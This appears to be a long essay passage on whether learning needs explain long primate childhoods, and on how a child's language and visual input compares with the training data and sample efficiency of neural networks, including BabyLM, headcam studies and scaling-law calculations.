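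Schuppli and colleagues compared learning with growth more directly. They followed 13 young orangutans at each of two sites, Tuanan on Borneo and Suaq Balimbing on Sumatra, and compared them with their mothers. At Tuanan, where an adult female eats more than 170 different foods, the young ate 80% to 99% as many kinds as their mothers by the time they stopped nursing. Soon after, when they began to travel alone, their routes were as direct as their mothers'. They ate simple foods at adult speed just after weaning. They needed several more years to reach adult speed with foods that took several steps to process, but they still did so well before they could have young of their own.

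The orangutans' bodies took longer to mature than their foraging skills. At weaning, their arms were about 75% of adult length, so they probably weighed about half as much as adults. Preliminary measurements suggest that they kept growing until around the age of first birth. Schuppli and colleagues conclude that growth, rather than foraging skill, probably determines when orangutans start to reproduce.

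Learning may still determine when young orangutans stop nursing. Sumatran orangutans have a more complicated diet than Bornean ones, including insects and seeds that they extract with sticks. Their young reached adult feeding speeds two to three years later and nursed until seven to nine years old, instead of six to seven and a half. When the researchers allowed for the number of steps each food required, the difference in feeding speed was no longer statistically significant. The Sumatran young apparently learned at about the same pace but had more to learn. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the study compared only two populations, and other differences between them could be responsible.

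The best evidence suggests that larger-brained primates don't need more practice to learn a given skill, whereas larger networks need more data under compute-optimal training. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2020), in *When ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny*, watched 128 captive primates of 36 species handle food over more than seven years. In nearly every species, the young acquired the same skills in the same order, from grasping with one hand to handling several objects at once. Larger-brained species reached the adult level later, mainly because they started later. They moved from one skill to the next no more slowly than small-brained species did. In 94% of the species, the young had the full set of skills by about the time they were weaned. For these skills, the delay seems to come from the brain's slow maturation rather than a greater need for practice, but hand skills in a zoo are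 only a small part of what a wild primate learns.

### Human foragers

Human children get food from others long after weaning, so they can take longer to become competent. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 23,000 records of hunting trips by more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. The average hunter was most skilled at age 33, and at every site skill peaked after physical and reproductive maturity.

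The peak is very flat, however. An average 18-year-old hunter already has 89% of the maximum skill, and hunters don't fall below that level until after 56. Hillard Kaplan's theory relied on older data in which men's food production peaked at about 35 to 40, after a much longer rise. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* (2026) suggests the theory may need to change to fit the newer results. It also cites a study of the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, in which people had acquired most of their skills by age 20.

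Koster and colleagues' results are compatible with the need-to-learn hypothesis but do not test it very severely, because the hypothesis does not specify how good a forager has to be before starting a family. Learning could explain why people wait until their late teens if 89% of peak skill is good enough, but if they had to master hunting first, they would wait until their thirties.

Children learn to gather some foods much sooner than others. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) combined records of 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. On average, a five-year-old brought back about 20% as much food as a 20-year-old, and a ten-year-old about 50%. For fruit, most of the improvement came early in childhood. For game and for tubers, which foragers have to find and dig out of hard ground, improvement continued into adulthood. The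 hypothesis predicts this pattern, but most of the original studies covered only one kind of food, so some of the differences between foods may be differences between studies.

The harder problem is that children grow while they learn. Pretelli and colleagues' measure of skill combines knowledge, coordination, size and strength, and their study could not separate the four. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (Hawkes, 2023) argues that size and strength explain the gap between children and adults better than teaching or practice does. Several findings support this. Pretelli and colleagues cite a study of the Hadza of Tanzania in which children who had spent time away at boarding school gathered food as well as those who had stayed at home. Among the Martu of Australia, a child's walking speed was a good predictor of success in hunting lizards. *Foraging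 and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* (2023) reports that foragers who knew more about local plants and animals did not bring back more food.

But among Tsimane hunters, knowing how to find animals made the biggest difference to how much they caught, and their success with large game peaked several years after their strength. Years of learning therefore seem to matter much more for hunting large animals than for gathering fruit or catching lizards.

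### Other explanations for growing up slowly

Brains also use a lot of energy, which might be enough to delay maturity even if children didn't need extra time to learn. The brain uses about 87% of the body's resting energy in newborns, 44% at the age of five, and 20% to 25% in adults, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Kuzawa and colleagues argued in 2014 that a child's body grows slowly because the developing brain takes so much energy. This explanation predicts that the body will finish growing at around the age of first reproduction, as it seems to in orangutans.

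Energy and learning are not entirely separate explanations, though. Schuppli and colleagues suggest that learning and growth compete for energy, so a young orangutan learns first and grows later. Koster and colleagues describe a mathematical model in which the brain develops before the body because this order leaves more time to learn. If so, learning could be the underlying reason for a long childhood even when the body matures last.

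Janson and van Schaik proposed in 1993 that slow growth protects the young from starvation. Juveniles forage poorly and compete with adults for food, so those that grow slowly, and need less food each day, are more likely to survive a shortage. Eadie's results fit this explanation too, since young capuchins that do badly on difficult fruits would be in danger when easy ones ran out. On this view, childhood is long because slow growth helps unskilled juveniles survive, not because they need the time to learn. Eadie also cites studies of squirrel monkeys, lemurs and other species in which learning, starvation risk or both failed to explain the long juvenile period.

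A third rival explanation is that late maturity might be a side effect of slow early development that takes a lot of the mother's energy. Barton and Capellini (2011) connected brain size to how much a mother invests in each offspring during pregnancy and nursing. A great ape's brain has reached its full size by weaning, so the mother's body supplies most of the energy to build it. Total brain size also hides differences between parts of the brain. *Why big brains?* (2021) reports that the size of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is most closely related to the length of pregnancy, and the size of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, to the length of the juvenile period.

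An older theory proposed that the mother's metabolic rate limits the brain size of her young. It did badly in tests, according to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023), and biologists now put more emphasis on how long parents feed their young.

Slow development may even be the cause of large brains. Hawkes draws on work by Barbara Finlay and colleagues, who found that mammals' brains go through the same 271 developmental events in almost the same order. Counting from conception, these events take about 30 days in a mouse and 1,000 in a human, and the extra time produces more nerve cells. Finlay concluded that a large brain is a by-product of long development. In humans the events end around a child's second birthday, and Hawkes thinks longevity explains the remaining years before adulthood. When our ancestors came to rely on tubers that small children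 could not dig up, grandmothers who lived longer could feed more grandchildren, so natural selection favoured longer lives. Animals with a lower risk of dying can safely mature later, and a longer period of growth gave humans larger brains.

### Surviving a long childhood

All these accounts have to explain how such late reproduction could evolve despite the risk of early death that Carl Shulman pointed out. If large-brained primates had the same yearly risk of death as other primates, fewer of them would live long enough to reproduce.

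Song and van Schaik found the opposite in wild populations of 18 primate species. A species with a relative brain size one standard deviation above average had a survival rate to first reproduction 0.77 standard deviations higher. The figure for body weight was 0.47. Species with relatively large brains already survived better in the first year of life, long before the young could have used much of what they learned.

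Song and van Schaik therefore attribute it mainly to parents in large-brained species being better at feeding their young and protecting them from predators. This care also gives the young time to learn. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that mothers with dependent young benefit from avoiding risks and reproducing slowly, which would help both mothers and young survive regardless of brain size. Eighteen species are too few to show which explanation is right.

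Slow reproduction may itself limit brain size. Even with no deaths, populations of the largest-brained primates could grow only very slowly, so any further delay might cause them to die out. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (2026) describes an estimate that an ape mother could not feed her young on her own if their brains grew larger than about 700 grams. A species above this "gray ceiling" would need fathers, grandmothers or others to help. The ceiling depends on food and help with childcare, and would exist even if the young had unlimited things to learn.

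### The cultural brain model

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, used a simulation to explore when large brains and long childhoods should evolve together. Each simulated animal has a brain of size b and an amount of useful knowledge a, which cannot exceed b. Its chance of dying before it reproduces is

$$d = \frac{b^2}{10{,}000}\,e^{-\lambda a/b}$$

where λ measures how much knowledge helps survival. If b is 50, an animal that knows nothing has a 25% chance of dying. If λ is 1 and the animal has filled its brain with knowledge, the chance falls to about 9%. A larger brain is therefore a burden unless there is enough to learn.

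In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, animals inherit their brain size and their tendency to learn from others, with occasional mutations. They first learn either from their parent or on their own. They may then have a second round of learning, either on their own or from other adults in the group, and some evolve the ability to pick out the adults who know most. The researchers ran the simulation for 200,000 generations under many conditions and treated the result of each run as a species. They measured the length of the juvenile period by the probability that an animal learned from adults other than its parent in the second round.

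Among species that learned mostly from others, brain size and juvenile period had a weak positive correlation of 0.17, but only when the group included species that relied on social learning more than two-thirds of the time. Among moderately social learners, the correlation was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Among species that learned mostly on their own, it was −0.53, so species with larger brains tended to have shorter juvenile periods.

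The negative result depends partly on how the model defines a juvenile period. If an animal spends the second round learning on its own, that time does not count, so a large-brained species of solitary learners is classed as having a short juvenile period however much it learns. Muthukrishna and colleagues note that their measure most closely resembles adolescence, the time between sexual maturity and reproduction, which few species have.

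The model also does not reproduce the pattern it was meant to help explain. The researchers compare its results with a correlation of 0.61 between brain size and juvenile period in real primates, which Joffe reported in 1997. But the model predicts no correlation for moderately social learners, and the researchers give capuchins and chimpanzees as examples of such learners. At most, the model offers a reason why humans, who learn a great deal from one another, might have evolved large brains and long childhoods together.

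### Inconsistent results from comparing species

Joffe's correlation is itself uncertain. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) repeated his analysis with data pooled from several sources and found that the relationship between the juvenile period and neocortex size was no longer statistically significant.

They then tested how much such results depend on the choices researchers make. For 40 primate species, they tried to predict brain size from body weight and every possible combination of six other traits: the number of females in a group, the number of males, age at sexual maturity, lifespan, the share of fruit in the diet, and how often the species had shown new behaviour. This gave 63 statistical models for the whole brain and another 63 for the neocortex. Each of the six traits appeared in 32 models of each kind:

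| Trait | Models with a significant link to whole-brain size | Models with a significant link to neocortex size |
|---|---|---|
| Age at sexual maturity | 2 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Males in the group | 2 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| New behaviour | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

A researcher could therefore conclude that either diet or social life drove primate brain evolution, depending on which part of the brain and which other traits they analyzed. Body size alone explains more than 90% of the differences in brain size, which leaves little for the other traits to explain. Those traits also tend to go together, since species that mature late usually live long too. Wartel and colleagues conclude that the data give no good reason to prefer any of the explanations examined.

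Dunbar's number, the estimate that human brains suit groups of about 150 people, is also poorly supported. With more data and an allowance for how closely the species are related, the estimate fell to 22, with a 95% range from almost zero to over 300 million.

Brain size and late maturity may still be related despite these results, because with 40 species and several overlapping traits, a real relationship can easily fail to reach statistical significance. But the results are a good reason to distrust any claim to have found the cause from a single comparison, including the more recent claim about survival.

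### What primates can show about networks

The need-to-learn hypothesis also differs from the claim that data limits the useful size of networks. The hypothesis holds that a species with difficult skills needs a long childhood. The equivalent of the network claim for brains would be that a larger brain is not worth having if childhood is too short for the animal to learn enough to use it. The hypothesis could be true even if that claim is false. For example, orangutans might need eight years to learn their diet, but still benefit from a larger brain within those eight years if they could get enough food to support it.

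The cultural brain model comes closest to the second claim, because empty brain space in the model is harmful and has no benefit. But Muthukrishna and colleagues assumed this when they built the model, so the simulation is not evidence for it. None of the studies of wild primates tests the claim either, because they compare species whose brains, diets, lifespans and parental care evolved together. An AI researcher, by contrast, can train networks of different sizes on the same text.

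Even if childhood does limit brain size, the limit would depend on whether the benefits of a larger brain outweigh the extra food it uses and the delay it causes. Brains could therefore stop growing over evolutionary time even if more nerve cells would still have made the animal slightly better at learning. This resembles a developer deciding that a larger network isn't worth the compute, rather than a network getting worse with more parameters. In primates, large brains plausibly correlate with long childhoods, but there are several competing explanations, and it has not been established that the time available for learning caps brain size.

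## How much experience a child gets, and what models learn from as much

Primatologists cannot vary brain size while holding childhood fixed, but researchers can estimate how much a human child hears and sees and train a network on roughly as much. Compared with a leading network, a child gets very few words but a great deal of visual input, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which is counted.

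### Counting words

The usual estimates are Frank's from 2023. A child in a talkative home hears up to about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and over 200 million by twenty. Reading two or three books a week adds at least ten million words a year, so a twenty-year-old who reads that much may have taken in 400 million. Some children hear only about 100,000 words a month, or six million by age five.

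Home recordings give similar numbers. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of eight American children, made over up to 990 days each, and found 6 to 27 million words of speech near each child. *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence* (Dupoux, 2016) estimates that people address 8 to 44 million words to a child by the age of four, depending on the community, and perhaps fewer among the Tsimane of Bolivia. Children at the bottom of these ranges still learn to talk and, as Frank points out, can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

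Reflection's Beam trained on 13.7 trillion unique tokens, or about 10.5 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word. That is about 175,000 times what a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard, and 26,000 times what the bookish twenty-year-old has heard and read. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training sets into years of listening at 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would need about 960,000 years to hear Beam's text. In 2023, Frank compared people with GPT-3 and Chinchilla and put the gap at 1,000 to 100,000 times. The gap has widened since then because training sets have grown.

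Such ratios compare how much each learner received, not how much each needed to reach the same ability, though people often quote them as the human advantage in sample efficiency. Beam also learned programming and a good deal of science from its text, which no five-year-old knows. A fairer comparison holds the skill constant. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) does this with BLiMP, a test of whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Two small models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, scored 74% and 81% after about 300 billion tokens, which is three to four orders of magnitude more than the 100 million or so words a child has heard by 13. Even this comparison depends on how well the researchers trained the models, as later experiments with much less text have shown.

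### Counting what a child sees

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that children have far more data than word counts suggest. In the interview in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{7} \approx 1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

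Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, explains that the 20 megabytes a second come from two eyes, each with a million nerve fibres carrying ten bytes a second. LeCun compares the child's total with a training set of 10^13 tokens. He counts these as 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. By this estimate, the child has taken in over 50 times as much data as the language model.

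LeCun has also given a much lower figure, quoted in *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. There he says the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second, which makes roughly 6 × 10^13 bytes in four years. He rounds this up to 10^14, the same as his figure for the training text of a large model. His two estimates for the child differ by a factor of 20, and under the lower one the child takes in no more data than the model. He concludes from the higher figure that people get most of their knowledge from observing and acting in the world, and from the lower one that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

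Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may teach much more than a byte of vision. Most of what reaches the eye in one second is nearly the same as what reached it the second before. According to Le, LeCun answered that a network needs redundancy to learn by prediction. Some redundancy is necessary, since nobody can learn to predict a completely random signal, but the ten-thousandth second of looking at the same wall is still less useful than the first.

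LeCun's own research gives another reason to distrust the byte count. He found that networks learn poorly when they try to predict every pixel of a video, because they can't guess details such as the texture of a carpet. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, his alternative predicts an abstract description of the scene and discards the detail. If a good learner should discard most of the bytes, the byte count is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

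One could instead count the images a child sees. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) uses several rates, from one new image a minute to one for every eye movement. Over 16,000 hours, a child would see about a million images at one a minute, seven million at one every eight seconds, and 58 million at one a second. The vision models in the same comparison were trained on 1.3 million to 3.6 billion images. DINOv3, the vision model used in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), was trained on about 1.7 billion.

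The choice of unit changes the answer by a factor of several million:

| Unit | Four-year-old | Network | Network's data as a multiple of the child's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, in a talkative home | 48 million | 10.5 trillion (Beam) | 220,000 |
| Tokens, at 30 for each second of vision | 1.7 billion | 13.7 trillion (Beam) | 8,000 |
| Images, at one a second | 58 million | 1.7 billion (DINOv3) | 30 |
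| Bytes, at 1 megabyte a second | 58 trillion | 55 trillion (Beam) | 1 |
| Bytes, at 20 megabytes a second | 1,150 trillion | 55 trillion (Beam) | 0.05 |

(Beam's bytes assume four per token, which is more realistic than LeCun's two.)

Counting what people do with their input gives a still smaller number. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that the human senses take in about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour reflects only about ten. Ten bits a second over 16,000 hours is 72 megabytes, which the optic nerve would carry in just over a minute even at LeCun's lower rate. This measures how fast people act rather than how much they learn, but it shows how little of what the senses take in visibly affects behaviour.

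### Children who cannot see or hear

Blind children are a direct test of LeCun's argument. They miss nearly all the data he counts, yet, as Patel observed, their general intelligence is normal. According to an article from the International Congress of Infant Studies, blind and deaf toddlers were producing words or signs for things they had never experienced, such as "green" and "hear", by the age of one and a half. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language mostly through touch, and later earned a college degree.

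Keller had heard speech for a year and a half before she became deaf and blind, and one exceptional person cannot show what is typical. These cases also don't show that a mind could learn as well from words alone, since touch is a sense too. But the evidence is fairly convincing that a child doesn't need anything like 10^14 bytes of vision to become intelligent.

### Language models on a child's ration of words

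In an August 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review* (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*), Frank said that toddlers begin to speak in sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2 trained on 30 million words becomes "a nonsense generator". That phrase describes the text the model writes. Feng and colleagues found that the same design, trained on 29 million words, does much better on multiple-choice tests of grammar.

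BabyLM is a yearly competition set up to find out how much better a model can do when trained on little text. Teams may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The standard 100-million-word collection includes 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia.

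In 2023 the winner was ELC-BERT, in which each layer learns how much to use the output of every earlier layer. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, trains on two tasks at once, predicting the next token and filling in hidden ones. For the 2025 contest, the organizers limited each model to processing a billion words, counting repeats (or 100 million in the smaller division). They had noticed that extra passes through the data kept improving results, which favoured teams with more compute.

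No entry beat GPT-BERT in the 100-million-word division in 2025. According to Charpentier and colleagues, GPT-BERT's best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winning entry, a diffusion model, averaged 58.4. In the smaller division, the winner beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3. The winning model was trained by hiding the tokens it predicted least accurately.

GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters for 100 million words, or nearly one parameter per token, which is 18 times what the 20-to-1 rule recommends. The version for ten million words has 31 million parameters, or more than two per token. Both sizes are within or close to the range that experiments with repeated text suggest is useful. The contest has not shown where extra parameters would stop helping.

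On BLiMP, some of the 2025 models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Learning to judge whether a sentence is grammatical therefore doesn't require hundreds of billions of tokens, and most of the gap reported in *Reading Without a Reader* came from the way those models were trained. For this one skill, models now need about as many words as an adolescent has heard, although they train on those words up to ten times.

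The models were much weaker in other abilities. They scored below both people and the large Llama model on a set of language-understanding tasks, even after extra training on examples of each task. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, they did only slightly better than guessing. In an award-winning paper from the 2025 workshop, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker is being irrelevant or uninformative.

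The most important ability missing from models trained on as much language as a child gets is learning a new task from instructions or a few examples in the context. The contest's organizers had hoped to test for this but gave up because the models couldn't do it reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the network circuits needed for such learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is five to ten times as many as a bookish twenty-year-old has encountered, yet a child who has heard very little language can learn a board game from an explanation. It isn't clear whether networks need that much distinct text or could learn this by training repeatedly on less, because the contest's rules limit training to about 1.3 billion tokens, including repeats.

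Adding pictures has not helped so far. In the contest's image division, half of the 100 million words are captions for 2.9 million pictures. No entry beat the organizers' models in 2024. The only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on the visual tasks, against 49.7 for the better of those models. On the language tasks, the organizers' image models scored 54.7 and 55.8, about the same as an ordinary GPT-2 trained on text alone (55.4).

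This is weak evidence about what sight does for a child. A caption describes an unrelated photograph, while a parent talks about the cup the child is holding. The organizers also supplied the pictures as the fixed output of another network, and they now think this may have held the entries back.

### Learning words from a child's own camera

Recordings from cameras on children's heads come closer to a child's real experience. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) trained vision models on SAYCam, a collection of such recordings, but the footage amounted to only about a week of visual experience. A child of two and a half has had roughly 100 times as much.

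In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on about 60 hours of SAYCam footage from one boy, or about 1% of his waking hours according to Science News' *How do babies learn words?* One part of the network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words an adult was saying at the time. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and words came from the same moment and less alike when they didn't. If "ball" is often said when a ball is in view, the lists for the word and the image gradually become more alike. Given a word and four pictures, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*.

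Frank and colleagues repeated this with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, and separated learning to see from learning words. They used already trained vision networks and taught the system only to connect words with those networks' outputs. The system chose the right picture 81.6% of the time with a vision network trained on 1.7 billion internet images. With vision networks trained only on the children's video, it did better than chance but far worse. The difference remained when the test pictures came from children's cameras instead of the internet.

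So a large part of learning a noun is being able to recognize the thing it names, and a count of words leaves out the experience that made this possible. Infants might get good vision from evolution, from months of looking, or from both, and Frank and colleagues leave this open. Even if good vision comes from looking, the child is still more sample-efficient, because a four-year-old who sees one new image a second has seen only a thirtieth as many images as DINOv3 trained on.

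At 4,000 waking hours a year, 2,441 hours is about seven months. One-year-olds have had more experience than that but recognize few of the words in the test, so the network with good vision is ahead at first. Children then learn much faster in their second year and overtake it. On a harder vocabulary test designed for ages 5 to 12, the best network reached only 48%. The human advantage in learning words therefore seems to appear after a long period of other learning, which a single ratio between a child's data and a network's data does not show.

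### Learning from one home's speech

Raviv and colleagues asked whether a network could learn from a single child's surroundings in the order the child experienced them. Their project recorded 12 to 14 hours a day in family homes. For each of eight children, they trained a separate network on the speech from that child's home, one day at a time.

The network starts with random parameters and no list of words or speech sounds. Its first part sorts the sound into 20-millisecond units, and its second learns to predict which unit comes next. Raviv and colleagues counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times. For one child, Coral, the network developed units that matched 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English. It also learned nearly all of 649 common words by 24 months, at about the same pace as Coral. Across the eight children, the typical difference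 in timing between child and network was 22 days.

The match is less impressive than it looks. Raviv and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, the amount of rehearsal and the frequency of updates separately for each child, so the networks did not predict the children's timing independently. The networks' input was synthetic speech generated from transcripts, without the noise of a real home. Predicting the sound of "cup" also differs from knowing what a cup is, which is what parents meant when they said their child understood the word.

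The network also needed much more repetition than a child could plausibly get. It learned few words with one to five passes through the speech, and needed about 25 to 30 passes to keep up with Coral. At eight hours of speech a day, that means about 200 hours of listening for each day of life. Raviv and colleagues compare this with the brain's replay of memories during sleep, but the brain would have to replay speech many times faster than normal to fit in that much repetition.

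Reducing the speech exposed the difference most clearly. Coral's home supplied about ten million words a year. With 30% of that, the network learned only 80 of the 649 words by 24 months, and with 10% it learned none. Ten percent is about 80,000 words a month, close to Frank's estimate for children who hear the least, and those children do learn to talk. (The network might have done somewhat better if the researchers had tuned its settings for the smaller amount.)

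### Choosing what to learn from

Children may learn so much from so little data because of how they get it. In a framework published in 2025, Caroline Rowland and colleagues argue that how children learn matters more than how much information they receive, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Rowland gives the examples of children crawling towards new toys, exploring them with hands and mouth, and pointing at what interests them. Each of these actions changes what the child experiences next. A child who points at an object may also hear its name when most interested in it. The framework draws together existing evidence and does not measure how much less data children need because of this behaviour.

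In the headcam experiments, Frank and colleagues had a commercial AI model check each frame against the words spoken at the time. The words referred to something in view in only about 10% of the pairs. Training on those pairs alone raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.8%, while training on all the other pairs made it much lower. A learner that could tell which remarks were about something visible would therefore need at most a tenth as much data for this task. Infants may be able to tell some of the time, by following an adult's gaze or because adults name what the infant is already looking at.

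In 2025, BabyLM tried to reproduce the social side of learning by adding a division in which a larger model, the teacher, corrects or grades what the student model writes. In the winning entry, the student finished stories and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, which is a poor substitute for a conversation about something both speakers can see. The student averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly below plain GPT-2 and well below GPT-BERT, although its behaviour was a little closer to people's than GPT-2's was.

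Recorded data can't show how much a learner gains by choosing its own experiences. Video from a camera on a child's head depends on where the child chose to look, so a network trained on it benefits from the child's choices. But the network can't redirect the camera when it can't interpret a scene, and the child's choices suited what the child knew at the time, which may differ from what the network has learned. A proper test would require a network to control its own camera or body for thousands of hours among people who respond to it.

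## Whether the brain's size explains how little data it needs

The networks that researchers have trained on about as many words as a child encounters are tiny compared with a brain. One of them, GPT-BERT, has about 120 million parameters, while the human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, over a million times as many. Larger networks need less data to reach a given loss, so the brain's size may partly explain why children can learn from so little.

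### The oversized-network argument

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares the brain's size with the amount of data it receives in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022). He counts each fixation, a brief pause of the eyes on one spot, as a training example. A person makes up to ten billion fixations in a lifetime and has about 100 trillion synapses, or 10,000 per fixation. Statisticians traditionally wanted fewer parameters than data, so by their standards the brain has far too many synapses for its data.

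Hinton tried a similar ratio on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, with a network of about half a billion parameters. A network that large could memorize a random label for every image, but when trained on the true labels, it learned the real patterns and could recognize digits. According to Hinton, this is because it soon makes no errors on the training images and then stops learning before it can fit accidental details.

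His experiment shows that a network can still work with thousands of parameters per example. It doesn't show whether the extra parameters reduce the number of examples a network needs. One could test that by training networks of several sizes on fewer and fewer images.

The 2026 LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the stronger claim that the brain's size helps explain why it needs so little data. An animal can grow more synapses by using more energy, but it can get much more data only by living longer. Evolution therefore produced a brain with a huge number of parameters relative to the small amount of data it receives. Such a large brain would be a poor use of a fixed compute budget, but it helps an animal learn from the limited data available in a short life.

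The argument treats synapses as parameters, but the number of synapses in the brain is uncertain. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. How many parameters each synapse is worth is even less certain. The essay cites a 2021 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, in which it took an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one nerve cell. This suggests that a nerve cell does more than an artificial unit, but the study did not measure how many nerve cells it would take to imitate an artificial network.

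### How much data size can save

At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 150 trillion parameters would need 3 × 10^15 tokens, which is ten times the central estimate of the effective stock of text and about as much as internet users have ever uploaded. The 100 million words that a child has heard by age 13 are about 130 million tokens, enough for a compute-optimal network of only 6.5 million parameters. The ratio only describes how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, so these figures don't show that a brain-sized network would be useless.

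The loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues can estimate how much data a larger network saves. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.0815 to its loss, and its limited data (1.4 trillion tokens) adds 0.0752. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term of 0.1567. If D′ is the number of tokens it would need,

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(\frac{0.1567}{0.0752}\right)^{1/0.3658} \approx 7.4$$

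It would still need about 190 billion tokens. With the original constants, it would need 320 billion, a reduction by a factor of only 4.4. A network with 150 trillion parameters would get most of the possible reduction, a factor of 6.7 with the corrected constants and 4.0 with the original ones. The exact number of parameters equivalent to a synapse hardly matters. If each synapse were equivalent to only a hundredth of a parameter, the corrected formula would still give a reduction by a factor of 4.3.

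Starting with a larger compute-optimal model doesn't increase the saving. In any such model, the size term is β/α times the data term, so making the network infinitely large reduces the data it needs by a factor of

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the formula holds, a larger model can reduce the data needed by a factor of at most about 7 with the corrected exponents, or exactly 8 if both exponents are one third. Chinchilla trained on more than 10,000 times as many tokens as a child hears by age 13, so size would explain less than a factor of 10 of that difference.

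Size can explain more of the gap when the child is compared with a small, overtrained model. By the same calculation, an infinitely large network could match Llama 3 8B with 55 to 170 times less text, depending on the constants. The model's 15 trillion tokens are therefore far more than the training method needs. But even a 170-fold reduction would leave about 90 billion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as the child hears.

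The formula also predicts an implausibly high loss of 4.07 for a brain-sized network trained on only 130 million tokens. A network with 34 million parameters could match that loss with 0.9 billion tokens, but it would be far less capable than a 13-year-old. Either people learn a great deal from things other than words, or they learn in a better way, or the formula fails when a network is this large relative to its training data.

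### Why the formula may not apply

A brain has over a million synapses for each token that a child hears. The experiments with strong regularization used at most about 18 parameters per token, and the formula comes mostly from networks with far fewer, so applying the formula to a brain is an enormous extrapolation.

The formula also describes one pass through the text with ordinary regularization. For 100 million tokens, it gives a minimum loss of 4.29, no matter how large the network is. Xu and colleagues reached 3.35 with 1.4 billion parameters by repeating the text and using strong weight decay. They used different text, so the losses aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the formula's minimum is not a real limit.

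Better training still leaves most of the gap. Q Labs' best ensemble was 12.9 times as data-efficient as a standard model. Multiplying that by the sevenfold saving from size would give about 90, less than a hundredth of 10,000. Even 90 is probably too high, because part of the ensemble's gain also came from having more parameters.

Matching Chinchilla's loss may also be the wrong test. The essay notes that by 2022, language models already predicted the next token better than people do. A child can explain a game or spot a bad excuse without being able to predict the details of patents and web pages. The gap for the abilities that matter could therefore be much smaller or larger than 10,000-fold.

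Researchers could test the argument at much higher ratios of parameters to tokens than they have tried. Training a network with 150 trillion parameters on one pass through 130 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, a quarter as many as Gopher used. The difficulty is memory, because the parameters alone would fill about 300 terabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times more. A network a hundredth the size would be far easier to train and would still have over 10,000 parameters per token.

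### What evolution can supply

Cotra says evolution may have given the brain built-in expectations about faces, the structure of language, the edges of objects and simple physics.

As Patel argued, the genome is too small to store a trained network. It holds about 750 megabytes, not the three gigabytes he gave, because each of its roughly three billion letters is one of four and so holds two bits. Storing even one bit for each of 150 trillion synapses would take 25,000 times as much space, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Mice also have about as much DNA as people do.

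A short rule for growing or adjusting connections can still save a lot of data. For example, many image-recognition networks have a rule, written in a few lines of code, that makes them use the same parameters to look for an edge everywhere in a picture, so they don't have to learn what an edge looks like separately at each position.

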